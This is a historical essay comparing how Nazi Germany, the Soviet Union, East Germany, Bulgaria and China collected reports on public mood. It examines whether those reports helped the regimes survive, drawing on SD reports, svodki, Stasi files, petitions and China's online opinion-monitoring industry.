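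Goebbels gave his best-known speech on total war in Berlin on 18 February, and the SD reported that some people were critical of it. Kirwin describes him as incensed, and from then on he led the campaign to cut the number of people who saw the SD's reports. In April he wrote in his diary that the reports were full of mistakes. In May, as Höök recounts, Bormann persuaded Himmler, the head of the SS, to stop sending them to all ministers because they were too depressing. Goebbels reasoned that men who often spoke to the public shouldn't know the bad news. Most Nazi leaders then had to make do with the party's reports and whatever their own organisations told them.

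Party officials objected on more personal grounds, because they felt watched and the SD kept reporting that the party was losing prestige. They mainly argued that the SD's reports were too negative, which wasn't absurd, given how the SD was judged by its superiors. In June 1943 the SD replaced the *Meldungen* with narrower reports on particular subjects, but this didn't satisfy the critics for long. In the summer of 1944 Bormann forbade party members to cooperate with the SD, Robert Ley imposed the same ban on the German Labour Front, the Nazi organisation for workers, and regular national reporting ended.

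Local offices kept reporting on the public mood. That October Ohlendorf scolded his staff for making too much of single remarks and reminded them to look at events as National Socialists. On 17 April 1945 an SD man in the Berlin district of Wilmersdorf was still recording rumours that the Americans would reach the city before the Soviets, along with a joke about swapping a gold party badge for seven-league boots.

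Kirwin and Schreiber differ on how far Goebbels himself abandoned the SD. Kirwin stresses his growing reliance on his own propaganda offices, but Schreiber finds that the ministry and the SD cooperated more closely until 1945, and that Goebbels valued the SD's quick reports on public reactions to his and Hitler's speeches. Both could be right, since Goebbels could have wanted to know how a speech was received without wanting a survey of everything that was going wrong.

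### What the German reports changed

The best-documented case of an SD report changing a decision had little to do with the public mood, although the SD presented itself as the voice of healthy popular feeling. In 1942 Ohlendorf's legal section gave the justice minister, Otto Thierack, a list of 72 court judgments that the SD's own lawyers disliked. In 43 cases where the sentence seemed too mild, Thierack handed the convicts over to the Gestapo, the secret police, which put them in concentration camps.

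Schreiber uses the case to challenge a flattering picture of the service. In May 1945 Ohlendorf wrote that he had wanted to create a substitute for public criticism, so that the leadership could learn what people thought and take account of it. Schreiber accepts that Ohlendorf had said similar things during the war, and that many informants believed them. But he objects that too many historians have treated the office as a kind of opinion research institute. Ohlendorf had also commanded a killing unit in the Soviet Union and admitted at his trial to the murder of 90,000 people. Schreiber thinks Ohlendorf and his colleagues saw both jobs as parts of building the same society.

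A passage in the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal credits the SD with a long list of good deeds. According to the passage, SD reports led Goebbels to forbid further attacks on schoolteachers, ended the Hitler Youth's interference in school life, and kept the universities open after the leadership had decided to close them for total war. The claim about the universities is the most specific, because the SD's evidence supposedly persuaded the Party Chancellery to change its position. It may be true, but the passage reads as a plea on the SD's behalf, and the claim needs support from the Chancellery's own papers before it can be accepted.

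The party's duller reports may have done more to keep the regime running day to day. Much of what local officials wrote was about inefficiency and abuses in public offices, and they hinted that these were annoying people. Höök reports that investigations and remedies often followed, and that the Chancellery took up many of the regions' complaints, however small. People who wouldn't complain about Hitler to a man in uniform will still complain to him about a ration office. A reporting chain that is useless for measuring loyalty can therefore help a government fix minor grievances before they grow.

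Goebbels also used mood reports to decide when persuasion had failed and it was time to frighten people. American wartime analysts, whose account Kirwin reproduces, worked out how he typically handled an unwelcome attitude. He first supplied arguments against it without mentioning that anyone held it. If that failed, he admitted the attitude in mild terms or blamed it on a minority. He then denounced it openly, often with threats, and finally publicised the punishments of people who had spread rumours or listened to enemy radio.

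It is very hard to say whether the morale reports prolonged Nazi rule. While the regime was winning the war, its victories did the most to keep it in power. The lowest morale recorded up to the autumn of 1942 followed a cut in food rations that March, not a battle, so the leadership could see from the reports where a concession would matter most. To credit the reports with keeping the regime in power, a historian would need to trace a decision on rations to a report and show that unrest would have followed without that decision.

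After 1943 the reports mostly described problems that only a change in the course of the war could have solved. The most serious attempt to remove Hitler, in July 1944, came from army officers, whose plans were not a subject of everyday conversation. The national reports stopped that summer, and the regime lasted nearly another year in far worse conditions without a popular revolt, until foreign armies destroyed it. This suggests that the reports weren't essential to its survival by then. The evidence is weak, however, because the propaganda offices went on reporting, the army began sending soldiers out to gather opinions, and fear of punishment may have kept people quiet regardless of what the leaders knew.

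### The Soviet summaries

The Soviet counterparts of these reports were the *svodki*, regular summaries of the population's mood. During the Civil War the army, the party, the civil administration and the Cheka all compiled them. Mail surveillance also grew. In 1913 the tsar's government employed 49 people to open letters, and they looked only for revolutionaries and other opponents or read diplomatic mail. In 1920 the Soviet government employed about 10,000, who read nearly everything in the post. Holquist argues that the monitoring of public mood took hold during the First World War, when the other great powers also adopted it, rather than under the Bolsheviks.

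In October 1915 the Russian interior minister ordered provincial officials to report every month on the population's moods, using a standard list of questions about workers, peasants, officials, teachers and students. Until then the provincial officials had cared whether people obeyed, not what they believed, and they had little idea what to write. They reported that the mood was satisfactory and then, every month until the revolution of February 1917, that nothing had changed.

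Army censors were more thorough, and their work shows how categories can affect a report's findings. They classed letters as patriotic, depressed or indifferent, and one summary from 1916 puts the shares at 30.25, 2.15 and 67.6 per cent. The year before, the elected council of Kostroma province had asked its village correspondents how people felt about the war. It classed 44 per cent of nearly 600 replies as depressed, 39 per cent as confident and 17 per cent as indifferent. Excluding the indifferent, 93 per cent of the soldiers' letters were favourable to the war, compared with 47 per cent of the village replies.

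Part of this gap must come from comparing different people in different years. The soldiers also weren't answering a question about the war when they wrote home. If a man wrote only about his family's cow, the closest category on the censor's form was "indifferent". But soldiers also knew that the army read their letters, and many tried to use the civilian post instead. One added a note asking the censor to let his letter through, "because you yourself know that we are being slaughtered like cattle". Most men who felt as he did probably wrote something safer.

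The Bolsheviks abolished the postal censorship departments when they took power in October 1917 and brought them back in 1918. That autumn a statistical section under M. S. Kedrov, an official in the Soviet inspection agency, worked out the categories that later reports had to use. Military censors copied out any passage that revealed a political attitude, whether positive, negative or apathetic. Roughly twice a month, they compiled these passages into separate summaries on politics, desertion, supplies and abuse of office. The Cheka sent unsatisfactory reports back with a list of their errors. It also required its officials to explain attitudes as well as describe them.

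A Bolshevik official could record quite accurately that a village was angry and had handed over no grain, and still be wrong about why, because he already had an explanation. During the grain collection of 1920–21, the authorities refused to accept drought as a reason for a farmer's failure to deliver. They believed he was holding grain back, and they often shot people for it.

### How far to trust the summaries

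When the archives opened, historians hoped they could learn from the *svodki* what people had really thought of Soviet rule. They used them to study topics such as workers' opinions around 1930, gossip after Lenin's death and Moscow's reaction to the German invasion of 1941. Holquist objected that scholars were strip-mining the documents for public opinion. He argued that the authorities had collected the information in order to change people, and that the idea of a public that supports or opposes its government comes from our own society and may not fit Soviet society. Soviet citizens also knew that the state was listening and meant to correct them, so what they said was partly a response to the state.

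A state that wants to change people's beliefs has good reason to find out what they are, including the unwelcome ones, so the purpose of the reports doesn't make them false. Holquist's other points give stronger reasons for doubt. If people adjusted what they said because the state was listening, a summary could record their words accurately and still be a poor guide to their views. Some parts of a summary therefore deserve more trust than others. A passage copied from a letter is good evidence that somebody wrote it. A percentage depends on the categories the censor had to use and on which letters reached him, and an official's explanation may be better evidence of the official's views than of the villagers'.

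Holquist also understates the defensive use of surveillance. According to one report, by 1944 the camp authorities had recruited nearly 8 per cent of the prisoners in the Gulag, the Soviet labour-camp system, into an information network. Holquist reasons that the network must have served to reform the prisoners, not control them, since they were already locked up. But prisoners can escape, strike or riot, and a commandant would want early warning. An informant network suits that purpose at least as well as re-education.

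The summaries clearly led to action. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police sent other agencies excerpts from 70 to 90 per cent of the letters they intercepted, for those agencies to act on. In the party archive from Smolensk, many slips carry handwritten notes of what officials did in response. A useful reporting system should leave such notes, and they are better evidence than anything from Ohlendorf's defenders. They show that officials reacted, but not that their reactions made anyone less likely to rebel.

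A rough comparison is the anti-Bolshevik government of the Don territory, which set up its information agency in May 1918, during the Civil War, a few months before the Soviets began regular mood reports. The agency had about 200 local posts, 60 larger centres and nine district departments. Holquist compares this network, which covered one province, in size with the one the tsarist secret police had for the whole empire. The Don government still lost the war, and the tsar's government, which had also ordered mood reports, fell. An elaborate system for learning what people thought was not enough to keep a Russian government in power, although the Soviets may have made better use of theirs.

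Even a rough comparison is impossible for the 1930s. The Soviet authorities carried out 86 per cent of their death sentences from 1929 to 1952 in just two years, 1937 and 1938. Gehlbach and colleagues' reasoning about the harshest regimes implies that the calm of those years is no evidence that the *svodki* were accurate or useful. From 1931 the same sections of the secret police both fought counter-revolutionaries and reported on the political mood. Even if historians could prove that these sections kept the party in power, they would still have to separate the effect of understanding the public from the effect of the arrests.

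## Archives of East Germany and Bulgaria up to 1989

The communist rulers of East Germany and Bulgaria lost power within four weeks of each other in 1989. Neither country was at war, and neither government was killing its opponents on nearly the scale of the Soviet terror of 1937. Their reporting systems were still working, so historians can compare what the leaders read with what happened next more easily than they can for Hitler or Stalin. Some historians think the reports misled the leaders, while others think the leaders knew how unpopular they were and could do nothing about it.

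### How the Stasi reported the public mood

After East Germans rose against their government in June 1953, the Stasi, the country's Ministry for State Security, set up an information group that wrote the first regular mood reports for the party and state leadership. Archivists trace the group's history in their notes to the Stasi's *Weitere Hinweise auf Reaktionen der Bevölkerung zur Erklärung des Politbüros* (1989), one of its last reports. The group grew into a department with three specialist sections but shrank again in 1957, when the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, clashed with the minister who ran the Stasi. It recovered after a ministerial order of 1960 set rules for reporting to the leadership. In 1965 it became the Central Evaluation and Information Group (ZAIG, from its German initials), directly under the minister, Erich Mielke.

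A former ZAIG officer who gave his name as Klaus insisted after the regime fell that the group's material came from "the broadest sections of the population". District offices compiled it and passed it to the regional administrations, which condensed it again. As a result, he complained, ZAIG was "no longer receiving the original information". Popplewell (1992), who quotes him in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, also cites a Stasi man's claim that the service had reported shortages for years. Condensing a report removes the details that would let a reader judge how many people had complained and how angrily, though it doesn't necessarily make the report more positive.

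The Stasi collected names as well as information on the public mood. A ZAIG report of 1 June 1989 on opposition groups named eleven people, and local evaluation units sent information to a central database of persons. In the city of Erfurt, Stasi officers opened about 3,000 of the 90,000 letters posted each day. Popplewell recalls that students he met in Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1989 generally believed that one in five of their fellow students was an informer. He didn't know whether they were right, but thought it made no difference, because people who believed it talked as guardedly as if it were true.

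### What East Germany's leaders could read in 1989

Popplewell argues that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution adequately and gave the party a distorted picture of society, which encouraged the party to resist reform. In his view, Stasi officers shared the party's ideology and believed, even during the revolution, that presenting party policy vigorously would end the discontent.

Dimitrov blames the collapse of the East European regimes on their leaders' lack of options. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), he said that the regimes foresaw 1989 and knew their popularity was eroding very fast. He called the collapse "a story about incapacity to act on the information that was available".

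Several documents in Popplewell's notes support his reading. On 31 August 1989 Mielke told a meeting of his officers that capable supporters of the party could show that its critics were talking nonsense. On 19 September ZAIG proposed a working group under the party's Central Committee to prepare arguments and other "offensive measures". On 8 October it reported that the party's supporters could not understand why nobody was arguing more aggressively with the opposition. Officers who thought their side was merely losing an argument had little reason to recommend free elections or open borders. Their vocabulary also limited what they could report, since according to Popplewell, ZAIG could not say that people wanted to "emigrate" to West Germany, because it did not regard West Germany as a legitimate state.

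The Stasi's *Hinweise auf beachtenswerte Reaktionen von Mitgliedern und Funktionären der SED* (1989), a top-secret report of 11 September on members of the ruling communist party, the SED, is less obviously distorted. ZAIG wrote that many long-standing members were very worried about the mood in the factories, and that some seriously feared for the country's political stability. People were arguing more and more aggressively about shortages, wages and prices, and many party members joined in and could hardly be told apart from anyone else. Workers increasingly blamed the leadership, pointed to its age and doubted that it could solve the country's problems. Resignations from the party had risen considerably in every region.

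ZAIG attributed nearly all of this to loyal party members. That probably made it safer to write and harder for the leaders to dismiss as enemy propaganda. But it also meant the leaders learned what workers thought partly from members who still wanted the party to succeed. These members feared instability, and neither they nor ZAIG predicted that the party would lose power.

The leaders could not check the reports against election results, because the SED had falsified the local elections in May 1989. The Stasi had apparently also misjudged its own standing with the public. In November 1989 the head of its Leipzig office, Hummitzsch, conceded in an interview that the attacks on the service had shown that people trusted it less than it had assumed.

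The surviving reports therefore support Dimitrov on how much the leaders could know about discontent, at least by September. Popplewell's case is stronger on the advice that came with the facts. Leaders read accurate accounts of resignations among their own members, but they also read that more vigorous argument would help, which was poor advice. Better advice might not have saved them, because by then many East Germans wanted to leave the country, and the government could hardly let them go freely without fundamentally changing.

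### Mielke's report to Krenz

On 11 October the Politburo, the SED's ruling committee, issued a declaration that it hoped would calm the country. Five days later, ZAIG reported that criticism had since become more widespread and intense. It now came from workers and long-standing party members as well as artists, intellectuals and students. Critics said the leaders had clung to a policy that plainly could not work and had failed to react since August. They thought the declaration came too late, and only because events had forced it. Many doubted the leaders were able or willing to reform, and they wanted younger people in charge.

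The report also undermined the Stasi's earlier advice. Many SED members in the factories complained that the party was still trying to solve its problems with agitation alone. Workers wanted practical solutions and clear answers about the economy, and if nothing changed soon, the leaders would have to expect a reaction from them too. According to the archivists' notes, the Stasi also expected spontaneous strikes.

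Mood reports normally went to members of the Politburo. According to its distribution list, this one was only for the heads of the Stasi, but Mielke also sent it to Egon Krenz, who was about to challenge the party leader, Erich Honecker. Mielke added that the report made it even clearer how serious the situation was, especially now that it concerned the workers. On 17 October, Politburo members, including Mielke, called on Honecker to resign. According to notes taken by someone present, Mielke said, "We can't start shooting with tanks."

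The archivists think the report explains why Mielke had become so cautious, and that he sent it to strengthen Krenz's position. The second claim is easier to accept, because Mielke chose who would read it. He may have already decided about Honecker and used the report to support that decision. The Stasi had not entirely ruled out force either. According to Popplewell, its Leipzig office received an order on 16 October to issue appeals first, so that if there was violence, nobody could claim they hadn't been warned.

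The report may have helped Krenz replace Honecker, but it did little for the regime. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and Krenz was out of office by early December.

### Dimitrov's account of how communist rulers listened

Single-party communist regimes have lasted longer on average than any other kind of dictatorship, and Dimitrov infers that they found ways to ease or solve the dictator's dilemma. In *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’*, an interview with Marquis, he named three main channels of information: the Communist Party, state security and the internal press, whose journalists write classified reports for officials. Bulgaria's state news agency, for example, reported foreign reactions to the fall of the country's leader in a special confidential bulletin.

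Unlike competitive elections, protests and freer newspapers, these channels inform the ruler without informing the public. Other dictatorships usually lack some of these channels. Dimitrov says they all have a secret police, but very few have an internal press, and their ruling parties, if any, reach a much smaller part of the population.

Dimitrov also distinguishes information that a regime extracts from information that citizens volunteer. People who suspect they are being watched may pretend to be loyal, so an analyst has to guess how much of what they say is true. A citizen who writes to ask for a flat, a job or an unpaid pension has no reason to hide what he wants. In the interview with the National Committee, Dimitrov even claimed that people "don't lie" in such requests. The title of his article on Bulgaria, *What the Party Wanted to Know*, calls complaints a "barometer of public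 opinion".

That puts it too strongly. A family might exaggerate how badly it lives to get a flat, and people who expect no help won't write. Very few of the complaints were political, and Dimitrov acknowledges that political ones could bring punishment. But officials could still add up thousands of letters and see that housing was getting worse in a particular town. Such early warning might let a ruler act before anybody protests, when a small concession would still be enough.

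Dimitrov found in the archives that complaints fell as the regimes approached collapse, though he had expected them to rise. Officials took the fall as a loss of trust. CACR's interview *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023) includes a remark by a regional administrator in Bulgaria, who said a shortage of complaints meant either that the authorities had solved people's problems or that people no longer trusted them. He could not tell which from the figures alone, so he needed a second source, such as the state of the shops or what informers were hearing.

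Dimitrov lists fourteen ways such regimes assessed discontent. East Germany systematically collected jokes against the regime, and he found a single Bulgarian report on people's dreams. Officials didn't know what to do with this material, since someone who tells a joke about the leader may only want to be funny.

### A well-informed government in Bulgaria

Dimitrov chose Bulgaria partly because its communist regime had ended, so he could follow its reporting system from beginning to end. Bulgaria also resembled China, his other main case, in having no Soviet troops on its soil. Its leaders could not rely on such troops if they misjudged their people, so they had to solve the problem of getting reliable information about them on their own.

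Officials didn't believe everything they read. A former employee of an official polling centre told Dimitrov that the centre used to report 90 to 92 per cent agreement with government policy. The pollsters told their superiors that this couldn't be true, "and they knew it". Officials were therefore more interested in how many people admitted to opposing the regime. Dimitrov thinks the polls became more accurate in the later 1980s as people grew less afraid.

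By then, he argues, the government had excellent information about how unpopular it was. A ruler can benefit from such information only if he can satisfy discontented groups with goods and money and punish a few opponents without punishing everyone. Satisfying these groups requires economic growth, and selective punishment requires a moderate level of fear. Bulgaria was losing both. According to *November 10, 1989*, a history by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, the country's leader left nearly 11 billion leva of foreign debt and 26 billion of domestic debt. A generous welfare state had also led people to expect more each year. This fits the theoretical prediction that accurate reports are less useful to a government that has run out of money.

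Dimitrov thinks moderate fear helps a ruler, whereas in the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, moderately repressive rulers are the ones in danger. But a ruler in that model learns only from public displays such as rallies. If he also receives honest letters about housing and pensions, moderate repression need not leave him so ignorant.

Dimitrov has also given a somewhat different account of Bulgaria's decline. The Wilson Center's *Ensuring Compliance* summarises an earlier talk in which he said that, until the 1960s, the Bulgarian secret police recruited informers with rewards and punishments, and used what they learned to imprison or torture opponents. From the 1970s, international human rights agreements made this harder. Most new informers were volunteers who wanted favours, and opponents often got away with a warning. He concluded that the police's declining ability to recruit informers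 and suppress opposition contributed to the collapse. This account can be consistent with his later argument if the remaining informers still supplied enough information. But it gives more weight to the loss of coercion, and informers who report in return for favours may not be very reliable.

The Bulgarian government was also poorly informed about its Turkish minority, which made up about a tenth of the population. Dimitrov says that communist regimes could not recruit enough informers among such minorities and received few complaints from them, so the regimes resorted to repression and forced assimilation. The historian Baev, in *Bulgaria's "Unnoticed Transition"*, calls the treatment of the Turks after 1984 a "detonator" of the crisis and says that their persecution left the country internationally isolated by 1989. If Dimitrov and Baev are both right, a lack of information did contribute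 to the end of communist rule in Bulgaria, because it had led the government into a damaging policy several years earlier.

### The removal of Zhivkov

Todor Zhivkov led Bulgaria for 35 years. He regularly moved senior officials around so that no rival could build up support. In 1987 and 1988 Bulgarians set up informal groups to campaign on the environment, human rights and reform. The secret services were shocked to discover members of the party's Central Committee among the leaders. Zhivkov ordered repression, which backfired. The party expelled the wife of Stanko Todorov, the chairman of parliament, for taking part in one of the groups, and Todorov tried to resign in July 1988. Baev thinks that soon afterwards some Politburo members probably began to consider removing Zhivkov.

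According to Dimitrov, they planned it in the summer of 1989. They had seen the Chinese army crush the protests around Tiananmen Square and judged that force would probably not keep them in power, because Bulgarians were no longer frightened enough. They hoped that a new leader and limited reforms would keep the opposition out.

Matovski's (2024) review of Dimitrov's book, *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, reports archival findings that Bulgaria's leader, Zhivkov, was very well informed about both public discontent and the plot against him. The archives also show that the plotters found the courage to act only after reading the security services' reports of growing discontent. Matovski concludes that surveillance hastened the end of the regime it was supposed to protect.

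Baev gives more weight to Moscow, calling the Kremlin's position the key factor. He describes how the Soviet ambassador, Viktor Sharapov, and a colleague brought together the Bulgarian leaders who wanted Zhivkov out. They didn't tell the KGB's representative in Sofia until the last moment, for fear of a leak. Baev was writing in 2001, when he knew of no authentic documents on the events leading up to the resignation and found that the participants' memoirs contradicted one another. Dimitrov later worked through far more archives and also distrusts memoirs, so his finding that Zhivkov knew of the plot may rest on better evidence. But files on what the plotters read are limited evidence of why they dared to act.

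On 24 October the foreign minister, Petar Mladenov, who was one of the plotters, offered his resignation to the Central Committee after Zhivkov rebuked him for having lunch with the American ambassador. In *Letter from Foreign Minister Petar Mladenov to the Bulgarian Communist Party*, Mladenov (1989) wrote that Zhivkov knew about all his meetings and activities. Zhivkov was evidently watching him, but the letter does not show that Zhivkov knew of the plot. Mladenov also accused him of leading Bulgaria into a deep crisis and wrote that the public had long been discussing this openly. If so, the plotters could have learned of the discontent without any secret report, although the reports might still have shown them how widespread it was.

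Accounts of the last days differ. According to the head of Bulgaria's state archives, cited by BTA, Zhivkov agreed to go after a series of meetings with Sharapov between 6 and 9 November. He resigned to the Politburo on 9 November, and the Central Committee accepted his resignation the next day. A speaker quoted by the broadcaster RFE/RL recalled that Zhivkov heard the news only minutes before the official statement. He may have known of the plot for some time without knowing how it would end. A partial explanation may be that he had agreed to give up the party leadership on the understanding that he would remain head of state, and the plotters then took that post too.

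### What rivals gain from a mood report

The cases of Mielke and the Bulgarian plotters show that a mood report can be more useful to a ruler's colleagues than to the ruler. A Politburo member who considers challenging the leader faces much the same problem as a citizen who considers protesting, because the first to speak may find himself alone. If several members have read the same bleak report, each knows that the others have seen the evidence too. By contrast, Mielke sent Krenz a report that most of the Politburo had not received, which gave Krenz a fresh argument and a sign that the head of the Stasi was on his side.

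The earlier arithmetic about warnings can include this risk. On a scale where losing power is a loss of 100, a perfect report was worth 14 to a ruler who faced a one-in-five chance of revolt. If circulating it raises the chance that his colleagues will depose him by more than 14 percentage points, he is better off without it. For the report that was right 80 per cent of the time, the limit is between 6 and 7 points. Once concessions no longer work, the report is worth nothing to him, so any increase in the chance of a coup makes it harmful.

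A ruler could reduce the danger by letting fewer people read the reports, but somebody has to compile them. Even if Honecker had removed every other Politburo member from the distribution list, Mielke would still have known what was in the reports and whom to send them to.

The party as a whole might gain from its ruler's loss. The Bulgarian plotters wanted to save communist rule by removing Zhivkov, which worked for a time. Mladenov took over and promised freedom of information but made it clear that Bulgaria would stay communist. Within weeks the Central Committee had agreed to move towards multi-party democracy. During a large demonstration in December, Mladenov told his defence minister that it would be better if the tanks came, and this remark ended his political career once it became known. The renamed party won the free election of June 1990 but had lost its monopoly on power.

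This also limits Dimitrov's claim that the regimes foresaw 1989. The plotters knew that people were angry and that force would probably fail, but they expected limited reforms to be enough, as did Krenz in East Germany. Kuran's theory predicts this combination of accurate knowledge about discontent and poor judgement about how far change will go once it starts.

### Did the information prolong communist rule?

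Communist regimes lasted unusually long on average, but this is only indirect evidence for Dimitrov's claim that good information prolonged their rule. They may also have lasted because they controlled most jobs and nearly all the news, and because the Soviet army backed several of them. Dimitrov chose Bulgaria partly because it had no Soviet troops, but even Bulgaria was less independent than it looked if Baev is right about the Soviet ambassador's part in removing its leader.

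The argument also risks fitting any outcome, because a well-informed regime's survival can be credited to its information and its fall explained by an inability to act on it. Dimitrov partly avoids this by specifying growth and moderate fear as the conditions for using information well. The argument would be hard to defend if well-informed regimes that met both conditions fell as often as badly informed ones.

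In the talk that the Wilson Center summarises, the historian Joseph Sassoon argued that Iraq's Ba'th Party held power for 35 years partly because it never relaxed its repression. The party used torture to extract information as well as to destroy its enemies, and it ruled until a foreign invasion removed it. Zhivkov also lasted 35 years, with milder methods in the second half of his rule. Two cases can't settle which approach is better for a ruler, but Iraq shows that a regime can survive for a long time without encouraging people to volunteer what they think.

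Matovski draws a different lesson from Dimitrov's evidence. He thinks communist regimes depended mainly on an implicit bargain in which people complied and the state looked after them, and that the regimes fell when they could no longer keep it. On this view, complaints and mood reports were useful because they showed officials what people expected to receive. To separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the flats and pensions themselves, historians would need to find governments with similar resources that knew much less about what their people wanted.

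## China's petitions, secret journalism and online monitoring

The Chinese Communist Party survived 1989, when its counterparts in East Germany and Bulgaria lost power, and it still rules. If good information prolongs a regime, the effect should be visible in China. But the evidence is thinner for recent years. Dimitrov told Marquis that he collected his Chinese documents between 2007 and 2019 and had not tried to access those collections again since. Researchers studying recent years have to rely on procurement notices, fieldwork in local offices and the timing of the leaders' decisions.

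### The harvest of 1958

The party's worst failure of information came during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign it launched in 1958 to merge farms into huge communes and industrialise rapidly. Local officials won praise for reporting implausibly large harvests and risked punishment for reporting ordinary ones. In December 1958 the party announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. The following August it cut the figure to 250 million, and China's official statistics now give 200 million.

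Harvest figures passed through the same officials as reports on public mood, and those officials had the same reasons to please their superiors. The state used the figures to judge how much grain it could take. According to official statistics, it took about 67 million tonnes in 1959 from a harvest of only 170 million, though it sold some of this back to the villages. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 40 million.

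Better figures might not have been enough. When grain deliveries fell short in early 1959, Mao Zedong concluded that peasants were hiding grain, much as Soviet officials had in 1920–21. That summer his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter, and Mao removed him. Villagers also tried to get word out, but post offices in the Xinyang district held back thousands of letters, according to *Tombstone*, a history of the famine by the former state news agency reporter Yang Jisheng. A ruler who wants to hear about local failures therefore needs channels that local officials can't close.

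### Journalists who write for the leaders

One such channel is the internal press, the classified reports that state journalists write for officials. Dimitrov says these journalists monitor social media and do old-fashioned reporting, and that some of their reports reach the top leaders. The state news agency, Xinhua, has also long summarised foreign coverage for these leaders.

An internal press gives a ruler some of the benefits that free newspapers provide in Egorov and colleagues' model, without the publicity. A Xinhua reporter owes his job to the party rather than to the county government he is writing about. He therefore has less reason to protect the county government, but he also has little reason to report that a policy of the top leader has failed.

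### Why a petition is good evidence

Chinese people can petition the authorities with complaints by letter, in person or online, so the government hears from people outside its own staff. Some Chinese scholars trace the practice back more than 2,000 years, to the Han dynasty.

Dimitrov argues that people who ask for help have no reason to hide what they want, and this applies to Chinese petitioners too. Someone who petitions over unpaid wages also has to say who owes him what, so an official can check his claim, which isn't possible with a complaint overheard in a queue.

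Petitioners are not a random sample of the population, as Dimitrov acknowledged to CACR, but the totals still show trends. In China, many complaints are about the loss of land. *Internal Government Assessments of the Quality of Governance in China* argues that the leadership values petitions because they expose corruption and badly implemented policies, and help it monitor trust in the regime.

Petitions have become easy to file. In most provinces more than half now arrive online, and in some the share is as high as 80 per cent. Yet the rate of petitioning has kept falling. Dimitrov argues that people have stopped bothering because the government seldom responds. He found the same logic in a remark by Xi Zhongxun, Xi Jinping's father, that more complaints mean more people trust the party. Kellee Tsai, who interviewed Dimitrov for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, was surprised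 to learn from his book that China has a lower rate of complaints than other communist countries.

Complaints also fell in Eastern Europe before 1989, so the decline in China's petitions may be a bad sign for the party. But people may have moved their complaints to city hotlines or social media, or local officials may have frightened petitioners off. The government evidently still wants the petitions. In March 2023 it placed the national petition bureau directly under the State Council, China's cabinet.

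### What happens to protesters

Dimitrov regards petitions and protests as substitutes, and says that protests have increased as petitions have declined. In *A Protest Society Evaluated*, the sociologist Chen built a database from more than 12,000 news stories and found that protests subsided after the mid-2010s, while the state relied more on surveillance and repression. Tighter control of the news could account for part of that decline. If the rest of it is real, people who gave up on petitions did not simply turn to protest, and the party may have been losing both sources of information.

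With his former doctoral student Zhu Zhang, Dimitrov analysed 65,000 protests from 2013 to 2016, the largest collection in the field. Police were present at most of them. They usually pressed people to disperse without violence, but in over 10 per cent of cases they used brute force. Negotiation and compromise were very rare. This fits badly with Lorentzen's model, in which the government tolerates small protests and buys off the protesters. The collection leaves out protests that never began because police had read the organisers' messages or stopped them on the way.

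The data came from the public, and they end in 2016 because the authorities detained the man who gathered them. He was almost certainly Lu Yuyu, who collected eyewitness posts and photographs of protests and published them online. *Social unrest in China* (Göbel, 2019) also used his archive. Lu was sentenced to four years in prison for "picking quarrels". The party pays its own journalists to compile much the same information, but restricts who can see it.

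### How opinion monitoring became an industry

Online opinion monitoring (*yuqing jiance*) is the Chinese practice of tracking what people say online and reporting it to officials and firms. The central government began to stress collecting online information in 2006 to head off protests, and in 2009 it encouraged agencies to outsource the work. That year the Beijing company GoLaxy was already advertising a monitoring system, using a recent milk powder scandal as its example. GoLaxy has since added language models to its products.

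The sociologist Hou (2018) found more than 900 companies that offered such services or owned the software, and a product manager told him the true number was over 2,000. State media also joined in. As of 2012, the monitoring office of the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, earned about $29 million, making it the second-largest source of income for the paper's online arm.

A 2016 directive then made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents". Ohlberg (2026) describes in *Outsourcing Influence* how courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices became regular customers alongside the police and propaganda departments. In *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, the political scientist Ong (2026) puts the industry's value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

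ChinaFile's *Message Control* examined some 3,100 procurement notices from 2007 to 2020. About 40 party and state offices in Beijing had each sought their own system. The city's traffic police expected 10 to 15 bulletins a day on sensitive opinion. A county in Guangxi wanted software that would rank its departments by popularity. The disease control centre in Tianjin wanted to watch 5,000 "sensitive" accounts, so a single contract could cover both the public mood and individual critics. One Beijing district required early warnings to be at least 80 per cent accurate. If one case in five were real trouble, half the warnings from such a system would be false, by the earlier calculation.

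The reports can be frank. On 7 February 2020, hours after the death of Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" about the new coronavirus, a company called Warming High-Tech was drafting a special report for the central authorities. The company said that public "grief and indignation" required an urgent response. It advised officials to send more help to the affected regions and acknowledge what Li had done, but also to shut down rumours spread with bad intent.

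### Who pays for the reports

Most buyers pay to find out what people say about them, so the vendor has little reason to flatter them. A hospital that learns of a scandal from the newspapers will want to know why its monitoring service missed it. If anything, the vendor may be tempted to raise too many alarms, since a month without any makes the contract look unnecessary.

Problems arise when the buyer of a monitoring service decides what to tell its superiors. ChinaFile notes that the political system rewards officials who keep bad news from reaching Beijing, although a failed cover-up can end a career. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) describes how this works, based on three months in the internet office of an urban district in eastern China. The office's seven employees had to monitor more than 60 platforms for a population of over half a million. They subscribed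 to a service that flagged critical posts and produced daily, weekly and monthly reports, written like official documents and almost ready to send to superiors.

The staff tried to get the posts removed before their superiors noticed. They could not order platforms to delete anything, so they used the "report" button like ordinary users. When the platforms began to give less weight to reports from their overused accounts, they organised nearly 100 people, mostly borrowed from other offices, to report the same post within minutes. In one week they targeted 301 posts and got 286 removed, according to the office's own summary.

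Much of this had nothing to do with protecting the regime. When people online made fun of the new mayor's clothes, the city's publicity chief called, and the director told everyone to drop their other work. Staff sometimes treated rumours about local leaders more urgently than scandals about national ones. The centre might also want to see these posts, because it could learn from them which local officials people despise.

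A ministry that collected posts a day later would therefore find the district calmer than it had been. Higher offices reduce this problem by running their own monitoring, and the district's staff most feared that a superior would find a post they had missed. That fear gives them a reason to report honestly about anything too big to hide. A scandal at a local hospital produced 5,226 critical messages in 24 hours, and an officer admitted that nothing could be done once a story spread that fast. So the central government is more likely to hear about a large scandal than about the small complaints that might have predicted it.

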